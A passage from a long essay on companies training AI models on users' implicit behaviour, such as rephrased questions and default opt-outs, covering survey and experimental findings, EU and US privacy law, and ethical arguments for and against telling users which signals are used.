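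People often miss even a short notice. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which researchers labelled a short nutrition text as written by AI. The label hardly changed how people rated the text, but only about 42% of those shown it reported that the text had mentioned any source.

Making people look at a text doesn't ensure they understand it. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to imagine their child wanted to use a learning app. Every parent had to scroll to the end of the app's privacy policy, then answer six questions about what the policy allowed. Five correct answers counted as a pass.

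The researchers tried six designs. One was plain text, while others highlighted the important terms, explained them in simple language or split the policy into sections. The most successful added seven slides after the policy, each shown for at least five seconds. Of the parents who saw the slides, 41.7% passed at the first attempt. Even this was not significantly better than plain text once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

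In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3% consented, so a company that counted only clicks couldn't have told which parents were unable to answer the questions. The figure might be lower for a real children's app, because these parents were in a study and only imagining the decision.

In the other three designs, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and 66.4% of them improved their score. Those who failed twice could not consent. A company that adopted this rule would have better evidence that its users understood the terms, but it would add a selection effect, because its data would come only from people with the patience and reading skill to pass.

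### Defaults

People in the experiments described so far had to make a choice. Many products instead apply a default setting and leave users to find it. A study of websites gives some idea of how much this matters.

A site's owner can opt out of having its pages used to train AI by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that lists which automated programs may collect the site's content and for what purposes. Many owners never write this file because the company that hosts their site or online shop does it for them. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and worked out who had written each opt-out.

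The table compares platforms that opt their customers out by default with platforms on which owners have to switch the opt-out on.

| Platform | Setting if the owner does nothing | Share of sites that opt out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Opted out | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Hungarian shops) | Opted out | 67.0% |
| Shoptet (Slovak shops) | Opted out | 62.4% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | Opted out | 60.3% |
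| Cloudflare's managed file (all five countries) | Not opted out | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace (all five countries) | Not opted out | 0.2% |

Differences between owners are unlikely to explain a gap this large, although owners were not assigned to platforms at random and a shop on IdoSell may have different concerns from a blog on Squarespace. The history of Shoptet's setting also suggests that the default explains the gap. The opt-out line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that the platform added it for everyone at once. Only about 1% of Shoptet shops had a line that permitted all uses.

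On the Czech and Slovak lists, defaults like these produced 78% and 71% of all opt-outs, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Without Shoptet's setting, the share of Czech sites that opted out would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%, close to Germany's 0.70%. Someone who read the original figures as a measure of opinion would have concluded that Czech site owners objected to AI training far more than German ones did.

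Lawenda's lists exaggerate the role of defaults, however. They came from Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages is a major source of AI training data. Common Crawl doesn't collect pages from sites that block its crawler, so the lists missed many owners who had blocked it. In a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains, defaults accounted for only 30% of opt-outs. Files that matched no known template and no other site's file accounted for 47%, although software had probably generated many of those too.

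Sites on a list of the most popular ones also opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. An AI company that respects these signals therefore loses a disproportionate share of popular sites, as well as many small Czech and Slovak shops whose owners may have no opinion. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its customers "delegated consent". The term fits refusals as well as permissions, because site owners may not know about either.

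Site owners made these decisions about web pages, and people may decide differently about their clicks or conversations. Chatbot companies mostly train on users' conversations by default, so if users leave settings alone as often as site owners do, very few will opt out.

Whether training is on or off by default also determines the size of the selection effect. Suppose 3% of users change the setting, and users in the training data would accept an offer 20 percentage points more often than users outside it. If training is on by default, 97% of users stay in the data, and the estimated acceptance rate is too high by 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points. If it is off by default, only 3% join, and the estimate is too high by 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 points. The gap would not be the same in both cases, because people who switch training off probably differ from the majority in other ways than people who switch it on.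 But a company that wants representative data still has a strong reason to leave training on by default, even though the inaction of 97% of its users is poor evidence that they agree.

A company can avoid the problem of inaction by requiring users to choose. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Most players in the 2026 experiment agreed to training when asked, which would keep the selection effect fairly small. But those players had come to take part in research, and users of a commercial app might refuse more often.

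### When a notice works

A notice changes the data roughly in proportion to the number of people who read and understand it, because people who know their behaviour is training an AI are likely to act differently, at least in situations like the ultimatum game. In those situations, a company probably can't inform its users without changing the data. When some users are aware and others aren't, the company has to decide which behaviour it wants to learn from.

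This gives companies a bad incentive, because an engineer who wants the data to stay the same will prefer a notice that people click past. A test that compares the data before and after the notice is introduced will make the least-read notice look best. A company could correct for this by quizzing a small, separate sample of users and judging the notice by how many understood it.

If people behave the same way after a notice, the notice hasn't necessarily failed. They may have read that an app learns from viewing time, decided that they didn't mind and kept watching as before. To distinguish these users from those who never noticed, a company has to find out what people understood, which it can't establish from their clicks on "agree" or their later behaviour.

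## What the law requires

In the European Union, a company that trains AI on its users' behaviour must tell them and have a legal basis, but it often doesn't need their permission. In the United States, companies are mainly required not to mislead people, and some states also require a notice. Neither system clearly requires a company to name each signal it learns from. Scientists studying the same behaviour would usually need consent.

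Suppose a company's chatbot learns from how often users rephrase their questions. A program compares each message with the one before it. If the user seems to be asking the same question in other words, training makes the chatbot less likely to give the answer she got. The company tells users that it trains its models on their conversations. This notice discloses the purpose (training) but not the signal (rephrasing), so a user who reads it doesn't learn that rephrasing a question counts against the first answer.

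| Rules | Must the company name the purpose? | Must it name rephrasing? | Does it need permission? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Unsettled | Not always, but users can object |
| US federal consumer law | No general duty, but it must not mislead | Only if silence would mislead | Usually not, unless it breaks an earlier promise |
| California privacy law | Yes | No, a broad category is enough | Not if users would expect the training |
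| Connecticut privacy law | Yes, for large language models | No | Usually not |
| US rules for research on people | Yes | Usually, as part of the procedure | Yes, unless an ethics board waives it |

### What EU companies must tell users

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable person. A log that links a rephrased question to a user's account is therefore personal data. Collecting that data already counts as processing it, so removing the user's name later doesn't exempt the company from the law.

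Article 13 of the GDPR lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them. The list includes the purpose, the legal basis, how long the company will keep the data and what rights people have. EU regulators apply this article to data a company gets by observing people as well as to data they type into a form.

Article 13 doesn't require the company to list the types of data it collects from its users, but Article 14 requires this for data obtained from other sources, so a firm that bought the chatbot's logs would have to name the categories of data in them. The difference makes sense if people know what they are handing over, but they often don't when the data are implicit signals.

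Other rules favour more detail. The information must be clear and intelligible. In guidance adopted in 2018, EU regulators criticise notices that say only that a company may use people's data to develop new services, because readers can't tell how the data will help. They prefer the example of a shop that tells customers it will use their past purchases to suggest other products, which identifies both the data and its purpose. A chatbot company that told users it learns from how they rephrase their questions would be following the same model, but it is unsettled whether leaving this out breaks the law.

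National regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells them to expect some detail about the model's type, functions and context when a company explains its purpose in training an AI model. "Training a chatbot to understand questions the first time" might satisfy them, but it only describes the goal, and a company could say it without mentioning any signal it trains on.

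A user can also ask the company for a copy of her data under Article 15. If it has recorded under her account each time she rephrased, she should be able to see those records. But she is unlikely to ask if she has never heard of the signal.

Companies that collect data from public websites sometimes don't have to inform each person individually. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), the EDPB accepts that doing so may be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company can hardly argue this about its own users, since it can show them a message on screen.

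### Consent or legitimate interests

The GDPR offers six legal bases for using personal data, and companies that train on behaviour mainly choose between two. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed, and which users must give through a clear action. A setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent, no matter how long it stays on. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

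A company can also use data without people's consent, on the basis of "legitimate interests", if its reasons outweigh the effects on them. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted on 10 November 2026, warns companies against choosing this basis just because it seems less demanding. A company has to pass three tests, record its reasoning before it starts and tell users which interest it is pursuing.

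The first test is whether the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. The 2024 opinion gives developing a conversational agent as an example that may qualify. Collecting data to reduce the number of misunderstood questions should therefore pass, but not collecting it in case it proves useful.

The second is whether the company needs the data. Training on rephrasing has to serve the purpose, and it may not, because people also rephrase when their own first question was unclear. The company also has to consider less intrusive methods that would work just as well. It could remove names or, instead of training on the data, compare how often users rephrase with each of two versions of the model and release the better one. If it needs a million examples and its users produce ten million a day, it will struggle to justify keeping all of them.

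The company could also train only on volunteers. It might reply that volunteers differ from other users, so their data wouldn't serve the purpose as well. The argument has merit because selection effects are real, but it would let a company cite people's unwillingness to volunteer as a reason for not asking them. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the volunteers' data had produced a worse model.

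The third test, which is the hardest to predict, weighs the company's interest against those of its users. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how private the data are, how much the company collects, what could happen to people as a result and whether they could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. The data can be private because someone who asks about a debt in three different ways reveals her finances as well as her opinion of the answers.

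A sentence in a privacy policy doesn't establish that expectation. Regulators may also ask whether the data would adapt the service only for the user who supplied them or change it for every customer. A user who rephrases a question might expect a better reply, but not expect her question to alter the answers that strangers get next month. In the British survey, more than half of regular chatbot users didn't know that their data could improve a model, which suggests that many people don't expect their data to be used this way.

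Changes in behaviour can count in this test too. The opinion warns that indiscriminate data collection may make people feel watched and censor themselves, which threatens their freedom of expression. The passage is about collecting public data, but the warning would also fit a user who stopped asking a chatbot about her health.

A company can strengthen its legal case by adding safeguards that the law doesn't already require. Under Article 21, users who object normally have to give reasons connected with their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The EDPB suggests offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins, and leaving time between collecting data and using them so that people can object. The chatbot company would have a fairly good case for training on rephrasing without consent if it provided a visible notice, an easy opt-out and a short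 retention period, but a poor one if it had only a line in its privacy policy.

Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle, because a company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also needs an exception, such as explicit consent. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that if a company collects a mixed set of data and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under this stricter rule. People often tell chatbots about their illnesses, so a company that trains on whole conversations has to filter out sensitive data well or qualify for an exception.

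### Decisions by courts and regulators

The same 2023 judgment concerned Meta's use of data from outside Facebook. The court accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when Meta collected so much data and users could hardly expect it. A company whose chatbot learns only from its own conversations collects less data, but it can't assume that "improving the product" is a sufficient legal justification.

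In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for the training. Public posts are very different from private conversations with a chatbot, though, and people who publish something at least know that others will read it.

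*AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the law firm William Fry's summary of an EU taskforce's report, explains that the taskforce treated training on users' prompts as a separate stage from training on data collected elsewhere. A company therefore can't rely on its justification for the original training when it starts learning from users. Chiara (2025) reports that in the Italian regulator's case against OpenAI, the company relied on legitimate interests and let users opt out of training on their interactions.

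Much of the regulation happens in private, before a product reaches the public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show their plans to the regulator. In March 2025, LinkedIn showed the regulator its plan to train AI on its European members' data. According to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025), LinkedIn then narrowed its plans, explained them better and offered an opt-out, but the regulator did not formally approve the result. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* describes a smaller correction for Etsy's chatbot, in which Etsy added a link to its help pages and stated how long it kept data.

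Such negotiations can improve a notice before users see it, but they create few precedents. Another company can't tell from LinkedIn's changes whether it would have to mention rephrasing in its own notice.

The fate of a model after unlawful training is also uncertain. The EDPB leaves regulators free to choose a proportionate remedy. If the company can show that the model no longer contains personal data and that running it doesn't involve any, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use. A company might then be punished for collecting the rephrased questions but keep what the model learned from them.

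### Reading emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, organisations that use emotion recognition have to tell the people exposed to it.

The definition covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as her face, voice or way of typing. It doesn't cover a chatbot that infers a user is annoyed because she wrote "no, that's wrong". The ban would apply if an AI office assistant inferred the same from an employee's tone of voice. It would also apply if a factory robot learned from workers' frowns, unless the purpose was safety.

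Counting how often a user rephrases a question isn't emotion recognition if the program only compares the wording. It may be if the program also measures how hard or fast she types. Reading that data from her device can also trigger the EU's ePrivacy rules, which generally require consent to store or read information on a device unless the service she asked for needs it. Companies may therefore need consent to collect typing data even when they could learn from the text of the same message without it.

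### The digital omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI without consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes known as the digital omnibus. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still proposals.

In April, EU governments opposed a new article that would name legitimate interests as a basis for AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), sent in September, complained that the latest draft mentioned the idea only in a recital, the explanatory part of a law. On 21 October, governments reversed their position and agreed on a text that put the idea back into an article. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.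 The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the governments.

The governments' text would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it used, and that those people could object whatever legal basis it relied on. Sensitive data could remain in training sets only if the company had collected them incidentally. The company would have to delete any sensitive data it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs.

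noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy group, interprets the text much more harshly. The group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing law. It is right about the right to object, which already applies to legitimate interests. But if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen expects, a regulator could still find that a company had failed it. Experts are uneasy too. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed training without consent.

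For the chatbot company, the change would mainly strengthen its argument that it has a legal basis and reduce the risk from stray sensitive data. It would still have to inform users, and they would be no more likely than now to learn about rephrasing.

### Deception and changed terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

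In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on customers' data and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes a trend towards such changes as developers run short of public text. The FTC staff's warning was non-binding guidance, but it followed the commission's earlier practice. In 2004, the commission acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' details and then changed its policy to allow this, even for details it had already collected.

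Whether the chatbot company has a problem therefore depends on what it has told users. If it has always told them that it trains on conversations, it can probably start training on rephrasing without asking them. If it told them that it learns only from their ratings, training on rephrasing would make that statement false. If it promised not to train on chats, it would need their agreement before using old ones.

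The difficult case is a company that tells users it records their behaviour to measure quality, then starts training on the same log. A reasonable user might take "measuring quality" to mean that nobody trains on the results, or she might never have thought about the difference between measuring and training.

The outcome could also depend on whether the omission is material. Treiman and colleagues found that people acted differently when they knew they were training an AI, which supports the view that people care whether they are. But a player who rejects $2 to teach an AI fairness hasn't shown that she would switch chatbots if she learned of an undisclosed training signal. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence that users leave or switch off training when they learn about the signal.

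The FTC can require an American company that deceives users to delete models trained on their data, even though the company has fewer duties to inform them. In 2021, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the algorithms it had developed with their photos.

### State privacy laws

California requires larger companies to tell people which categories of personal information they collect and why, either before or when they collect it. One category is electronic activity, which includes how someone interacts with a website or app. The chatbot company could therefore describe rephrasing as "information about your interactions with our service". Users can stop the company from selling their data or sharing them for targeted advertising, but this right doesn't cover the company's own training.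 If the training went beyond what users would reasonably expect and wasn't compatible with the context in which the data were collected, the company would need their consent.

Since January 2026, California has also required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must describe the types of data and state whether they include personal information. A developer might mention user interactions, but the law requires only a high-level description, and few users will look for the summary.

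Connecticut has gone further and, since July 2026, has required privacy notices to state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. A company can comply with one sentence, so users may learn whether it trains on their data but not which of their behaviour it uses.

Older laws against eavesdropping may matter more when a business gets its chatbot from another company. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before someone records it, and its wiretapping law restricts outsiders who listen in. In 2025, a federal judge let a lawsuit against Google proceed because Google was allegedly able to use recorded customer-service calls to train its own AI models. That ability could make Google an outsider rather than the business's tool, though courts disagree about whether it is enough. If a shop's chatbot supplier can learn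 from customers' rephrased questions for its own purposes, those customers may be able to sue even though the shop was free to read their messages.

*Training AI on User-Generated Content*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes that states use consumer protection law to require an opt-in for AI training. It concerns material that people publish, such as videos and photographs, but not implicit signals in private chatbot conversations, like a rephrased question. A state that adopted the proposal could therefore give people more control over a holiday photo than over those signals.

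### Workplace data

In the EU, an employer can rarely rely on consent, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. It usually has to pass the legitimate-interests test or find another legal basis, and national law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council, which employees elect, has a say over technology that can monitor staff. An employer that wanted to train AI on how its staff rephrase would have to tell them and negotiate with any works council.

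Employees' access to their own data could weaken. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the omnibus would reduce workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their employment rights, and similar requests could reveal which signals an employer records.

American employers have much more freedom. New York requires private employers that monitor email, internet use or phone calls to give new staff written notice and have them acknowledge it, but staff have no right to refuse the monitoring. California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023, so large employers there must tell staff what data they collect and why. These looser rules help explain how Meta could begin by recording its American staff without letting them opt out.

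### Research on people

Federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, generally require informed consent. They apply to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities extend them to other work. Researchers must explain the study's purpose, procedures and risks, and that taking part is voluntary. In a study of how people rephrase questions to a chatbot, the description of the procedures would normally include what the researchers record.

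An ethics board can waive or alter consent under five conditions. The study must carry no more than minimal risk, and it must be impractical to run without the waiver or change. If it uses identifiable data, it must also be impractical to run with anonymous data. The waiver or change must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the researchers should give participants more information afterwards where appropriate. For the rephrasing study, the researchers could argue that people would rephrase differently if they knew their rephrasing was being used. A board might then let them tell participants about a "study of conversations with AI" and explain the rest at the end. If the researchers only analysed old logs that they couldn't link to anyone, the rules would not require consent.

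The ethics code for American psychologists sets stricter limits on deception, allowing it only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. Researchers must not deceive people about severe pain or distress, and they must explain the deception as soon as they can and let participants withdraw their data. The music experiment by Cen and colleagues involved mild deception, since participants read about an algorithm that was not choosing their songs.

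A company that runs the rephrasing study to improve its own product normally avoids these rules, because it has no federal funding and isn't trying to produce general knowledge. Facebook exposed this gap in 2012, when it altered the feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether their emotions would spread. Academics at Cornell University helped design the study and analyse the results, but the university's ethics board decided it didn't have to review the work because Facebook had collected the data. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that users had not been able to give informed consent or opt out.

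Researchers who get permission not to tell participants that their rephrasing is being studied usually have to tell them when the study ends. A chatbot company's training has no such end, and no American rule requires the company to tell users later which of their habits the model learned from.

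## Arguments for and against learning without telling

A company can obey the law without naming every signal it trains on, but its users may still have a moral claim to know. Those who oppose telling users argue that it would spoil the data, that the use is harmless, that users accepted it and that nobody reads notices anyway. These arguments can sometimes justify temporarily withholding details from people who have agreed not to be told, but they are much weaker as a defence of never telling users at all.

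### The Facebook study

The closest precedent is Facebook's 2012 experiment on whether emotions spread between its users. For one week in January, the company showed some users fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer posts containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded her news feed, though she could still find it on her friend's page. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

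Users who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones.

The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Verma (2014) explains the journal's doubts about this in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, but accepts that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research. Facebook and the study's lead author apologised. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) write in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

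In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) objects that academics at a university would normally have needed both consent and an ethics board's approval. He warns that universities could avoid these rules by leaving enough of the work to a company. In *Bioethicists defend 'manipulative' Facebook study*, Symons quotes a group of bioethicists who defended the study, pointing out that Facebook changes its algorithm all the time. Some thought users could reasonably expect such a study. Others thought it added little or no risk and that asking for consent might have biased the results. The group feared that the outcry would drive such research into secrecy or stop it.

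Silent training is milder than the Facebook study in one respect. Facebook changed what people saw to observe their reactions, while a chatbot company may only record what its users would have done anyway. But training can continue for years without any publication, whereas the Facebook experiment lasted a week and ended in a published paper. Training also changes what other users see. According to a post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, experiments to improve a product escape the scrutiny that published research receives, although they are probably riskier for users and less useful to everyone else.

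### Whether telling people spoils the signal

Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, makes the most careful case for experimenting on people without telling them. Her example is a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of a similar age save. The executive could send this letter to a random half of the staff and the usual letter to the rest. Announcing the experiment first would itself change how employees behave, so the executive would not learn what the letter does.

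Meyer thinks people are wrong to find this experiment more suspicious than sending the untested letter to everyone, a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". It is uncertain whether people make this mistake. Meyer and other researchers later reported that people object to experiments comparing two policies they would accept separately. But Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, corrected a statistical problem, and the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than the worse of its two policies. Users who object to silent training may therefore dislike what the company is doing rather than experiments themselves.

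Applied to training, the argument for silence makes three claims:

1. People who learn that a signal trains a system will change the behaviour that produces it.
2. The change will make the data worse.
3. The company's need for accurate data outweighs the user's claim to know.

**Behaviour will change.** Experiments support this claim, but mainly for people who have the training in mind. Most notices in apps are easy to ignore. If one user in fifty takes in a notice and those users' acceptance rate falls by 20 percentage points, the average rate across all users falls by only 0.4 points. A company that has never compared users with and without a notice is only guessing that a notice would spoil its data.

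The effect of telling people also depends on which behaviour the system learns from. Users can easily stop rephrasing their questions, but they can't easily control how long they hesitate or whether they frown. Telling them that a system learns from their facial expressions may therefore change the data less than telling them that it learns from their ratings, even though many would consider their expressions more private.

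**The change will make the data worse.** This depends on what the company wants to learn. Meyer's chief executive wants to know how employees respond to ordinary letters, so any response to the announcement is an error. Meta similarly said it was recording its staff because its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, according to Toohey. An employee who hid a clumsy shortcut would have made the examples less realistic. Yet Meta announced the recording, so it evidently expected the data to be useful anyway.

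A company might train a chatbot by treating a rephrased question as a sign that the previous answer was bad. A user who rephrases because her own question was unclear would then mislead the company. If she knew that rephrasing counted against the answer, she might add that the mistake was hers. That would improve the data, as can happen when people teach a system deliberately.

Some informed users would cheat, and spammers could exploit the exact weight of every signal if the company published it. This is a good reason to keep the weights secret, but the company can still tell users that it learns from rephrasing.

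A company training a model also has to keep the secret much longer than someone running an experiment. The chief executive can explain everything once employees have made their choices, but a company that never wants its users to adapt has to keep them uninformed for as long as it trains. If a journalist then reveals the signal, the company's users will know about it, but its model will have learned from people who didn't.

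**Accuracy outweighs the user's claim.** This is a moral judgement, and the hardest of the three claims to defend for ordinary commercial training. It depends on how much users gain from more accurate data and whether the company could get that data another way. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and the company wants to know which answers confuse people. If people stopped asking about overdoses when they learned that the model trained on their questions, some could come to harm. Not telling users for a few weeks, with approval from an outside board, might be reasonable. Keeping users ignorant so that they spend 0.5% longer watching videos is much harder to justify.

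Meyer's conditions would rule out much of the training that companies do without telling people. The risk must be low, the experiment must study effects on the people it affects, and not telling them must be necessary for valid results. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, objected that companies sometimes experiment to extract money from their users. Meyer replied that her argument does not cover such experiments, and that she favours outside review beforehand and an explanation afterwards. A company that uses her argument should accept these conditions too.

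Her comparison also fits training poorly. Without a secret experiment, the chief executive may never find out whether the letter works. A chatbot company that tells users it learns from their rephrased questions will still receive such questions, but from people who know they are used for training.

If users would act very differently once they knew about a signal, the company gains a lot from keeping quiet, but the users probably also care about the signal. Users may not mind a signal that wouldn't change how they act, but then the company has no need to keep quiet about it. A change in behaviour doesn't always show a serious objection, however, because people can also react to a notice out of embarrassment or a wish to please.

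### Harm, acceptance and the burden of notices

A company might argue instead that its training harms nobody and improves the service, so users don't need to know. Yarkoni (2014, *In defense of Facebook*) doubts that Facebook's experiment changed many people's feelings. Someone who reads that an acquaintance's father has died may feel no sadder but still decide not to post her own good news. The effects were so small that a few such decisions could explain them.

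But a small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. The main effects in Facebook's experiment were about 0.02 standard deviations. The average would be the same if one person in a hundred changed by 2 standard deviations and nobody else changed.

With training, stored records may be more dangerous than the learning itself, as the exposure of Meta's recordings showed. The improvement is also uncertain, as the unwanted goodbyes from Meta's chatbot showed. People can also have a claim to the truth even when a falsehood does no harm. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, gives the example of a person who has a right not to be deceived about her bank balance even if she has no plans for the money.

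Companies can also reply that users agree to the training by continuing to use a product whose terms mention it. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, describes this as the main American approach to privacy and includes it among the law's "fictions of consent".

The argument is weak where it treats continued use as agreement. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, describes grandparents who must accept a social network's policy or stop seeing pictures of their grandchildren. He thinks such acceptance expresses resignation rather than a decision. Klugman, in *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, argues that if companies won't follow research ethics voluntarily, people must stop using their products or governments must require oversight.

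A defender could answer that we hold people to car rental contracts they haven't read. That seems fair for terms a customer would expect, such as returning the car with a full tank. But about half of chatbot users in two surveys did not know that their conversations could train a model, so they can hardly have expected one to learn from their tone.

The last argument for silence is that constant notices burden people and get ignored, so companies may as well leave them out. Susser cites a 2008 estimate that it would take the average person 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy she encountered online. He agrees that this ruins consent, because people who waive a right need to understand what they are giving up. But a notice can help someone who understands much less. It can alert her to a problem, and it gives journalists and campaigners something to examine on her behalf.

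Notices can also be much shorter. A 15-word sentence takes about four seconds to read, so one sentence from each of 50 services would take just over three minutes a year. The burden of reading notices is a good reason not to interrupt a user every time she rephrases a question, but it doesn't justify hiding the practice. The argument about burden is also hard to reconcile with the one about spoiled data, because a notice that everyone ignores can't change how they behave.

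### Why users may have a claim to know

One argument for telling people is that they are entitled to decide what they help to make. Users supply some of the material from which a company builds its model, and they may object to what it builds. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) make a similar argument in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, drawing on theory and interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe participation as a ladder on which people need first to be informed, then to consent, and finally to have some power over the outcome, with each step depending on the ones before it.

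Critics are most likely to question whether users are entitled to a veto. Every purchase in a supermarket influences what the shop stocks, but shoppers can't veto those decisions, and one user among a hundred million contributes even less to a chatbot. But shoppers know that shops count what they sell, so the comparison supports training without a veto better than it supports training in secret. The claim to a veto is stronger for people who contribute a lot or have much to lose, such as an employee whose recorded work might train her replacement.

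A company that stays silent can also exploit a false belief. A user thinks that rephrasing a question affects only her own conversation. The company knows that many users believe this and could easily correct them, but it benefits from their mistake because they would act differently if they knew the truth.

The company can object that it has only withheld information, not lied. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) draw this distinction in medicine in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*. In an ordinary drug trial, doctors withhold information about who receives a placebo (a pill without a drug in it), but they don't tell a patient that her placebo is a drug. But unlike the chatbot's users, those patients know that something is being kept from them.

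Whether silence is dishonest also depends on the reason for it. Um imagines a participant who would have refused to take part if she had known that the laboratory's walls were pink. A researcher who didn't mention the walls because it never occurred to him that they mattered has not been dishonest. A company that keeps quiet because informed users would behave differently does not have that excuse, even if it has told no lies, because its defence depends on the information mattering to those users.

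Another argument is that people choose what to write, but not everything a program can infer from it. A user who asks about a debt three times has chosen to disclose the debt but not her fear, and she can't know what the company will learn by combining these questions with her others. People read each other's moods all the time, and a bank clerk would notice her fear too, but the clerk would not normally record it and use it to train an AI that millions of strangers use.

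Finally, people who know about a signal can steer the system, and people who don't know can't. Suppose 5% of users know that a chatbot learns from rephrasing, and therefore rephrase three times as often as everyone else. They supply

(0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 14%

of the rephrased questions, and the model leans towards their preferences. Telling everyone would not make their influence equal, since some people have more time and skill than others, and steering often fails. But it would remove an advantage that comes only from knowing something the company has kept from everybody else.

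### Privacy as appropriate flow

The bank clerk's case depends on where information goes and what happens to it there. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum builds her account of privacy, contextual integrity, on this idea, and uses it to judge flows of information and explain why some cause public outcry (Nissenbaum 2007). Each social setting has its own norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. When a patient tells her doctor about a rash, the doctor may tell a specialist. Telling her employer would violate the norms of medicine, even though the rash was never a complete secret.

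Under the framework, whether it is appropriate to use the same rephrased question depends on what it is used for. If the chatbot uses it to write a better reply, the information stays within the conversation and serves the user's purpose in giving it. If the company uses it to train a model for all its customers, the information has a new use that she may not expect. If the company infers from it that she is anxious about money and tells a lender, the flow of information is clearly inappropriate.

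A notice could make the training less surprising, but it would hardly make it acceptable to tip off the lender. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer privacy policies can't solve the problem, because nobody can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She wants rules for each setting that limit what websites collect and who they share it with.

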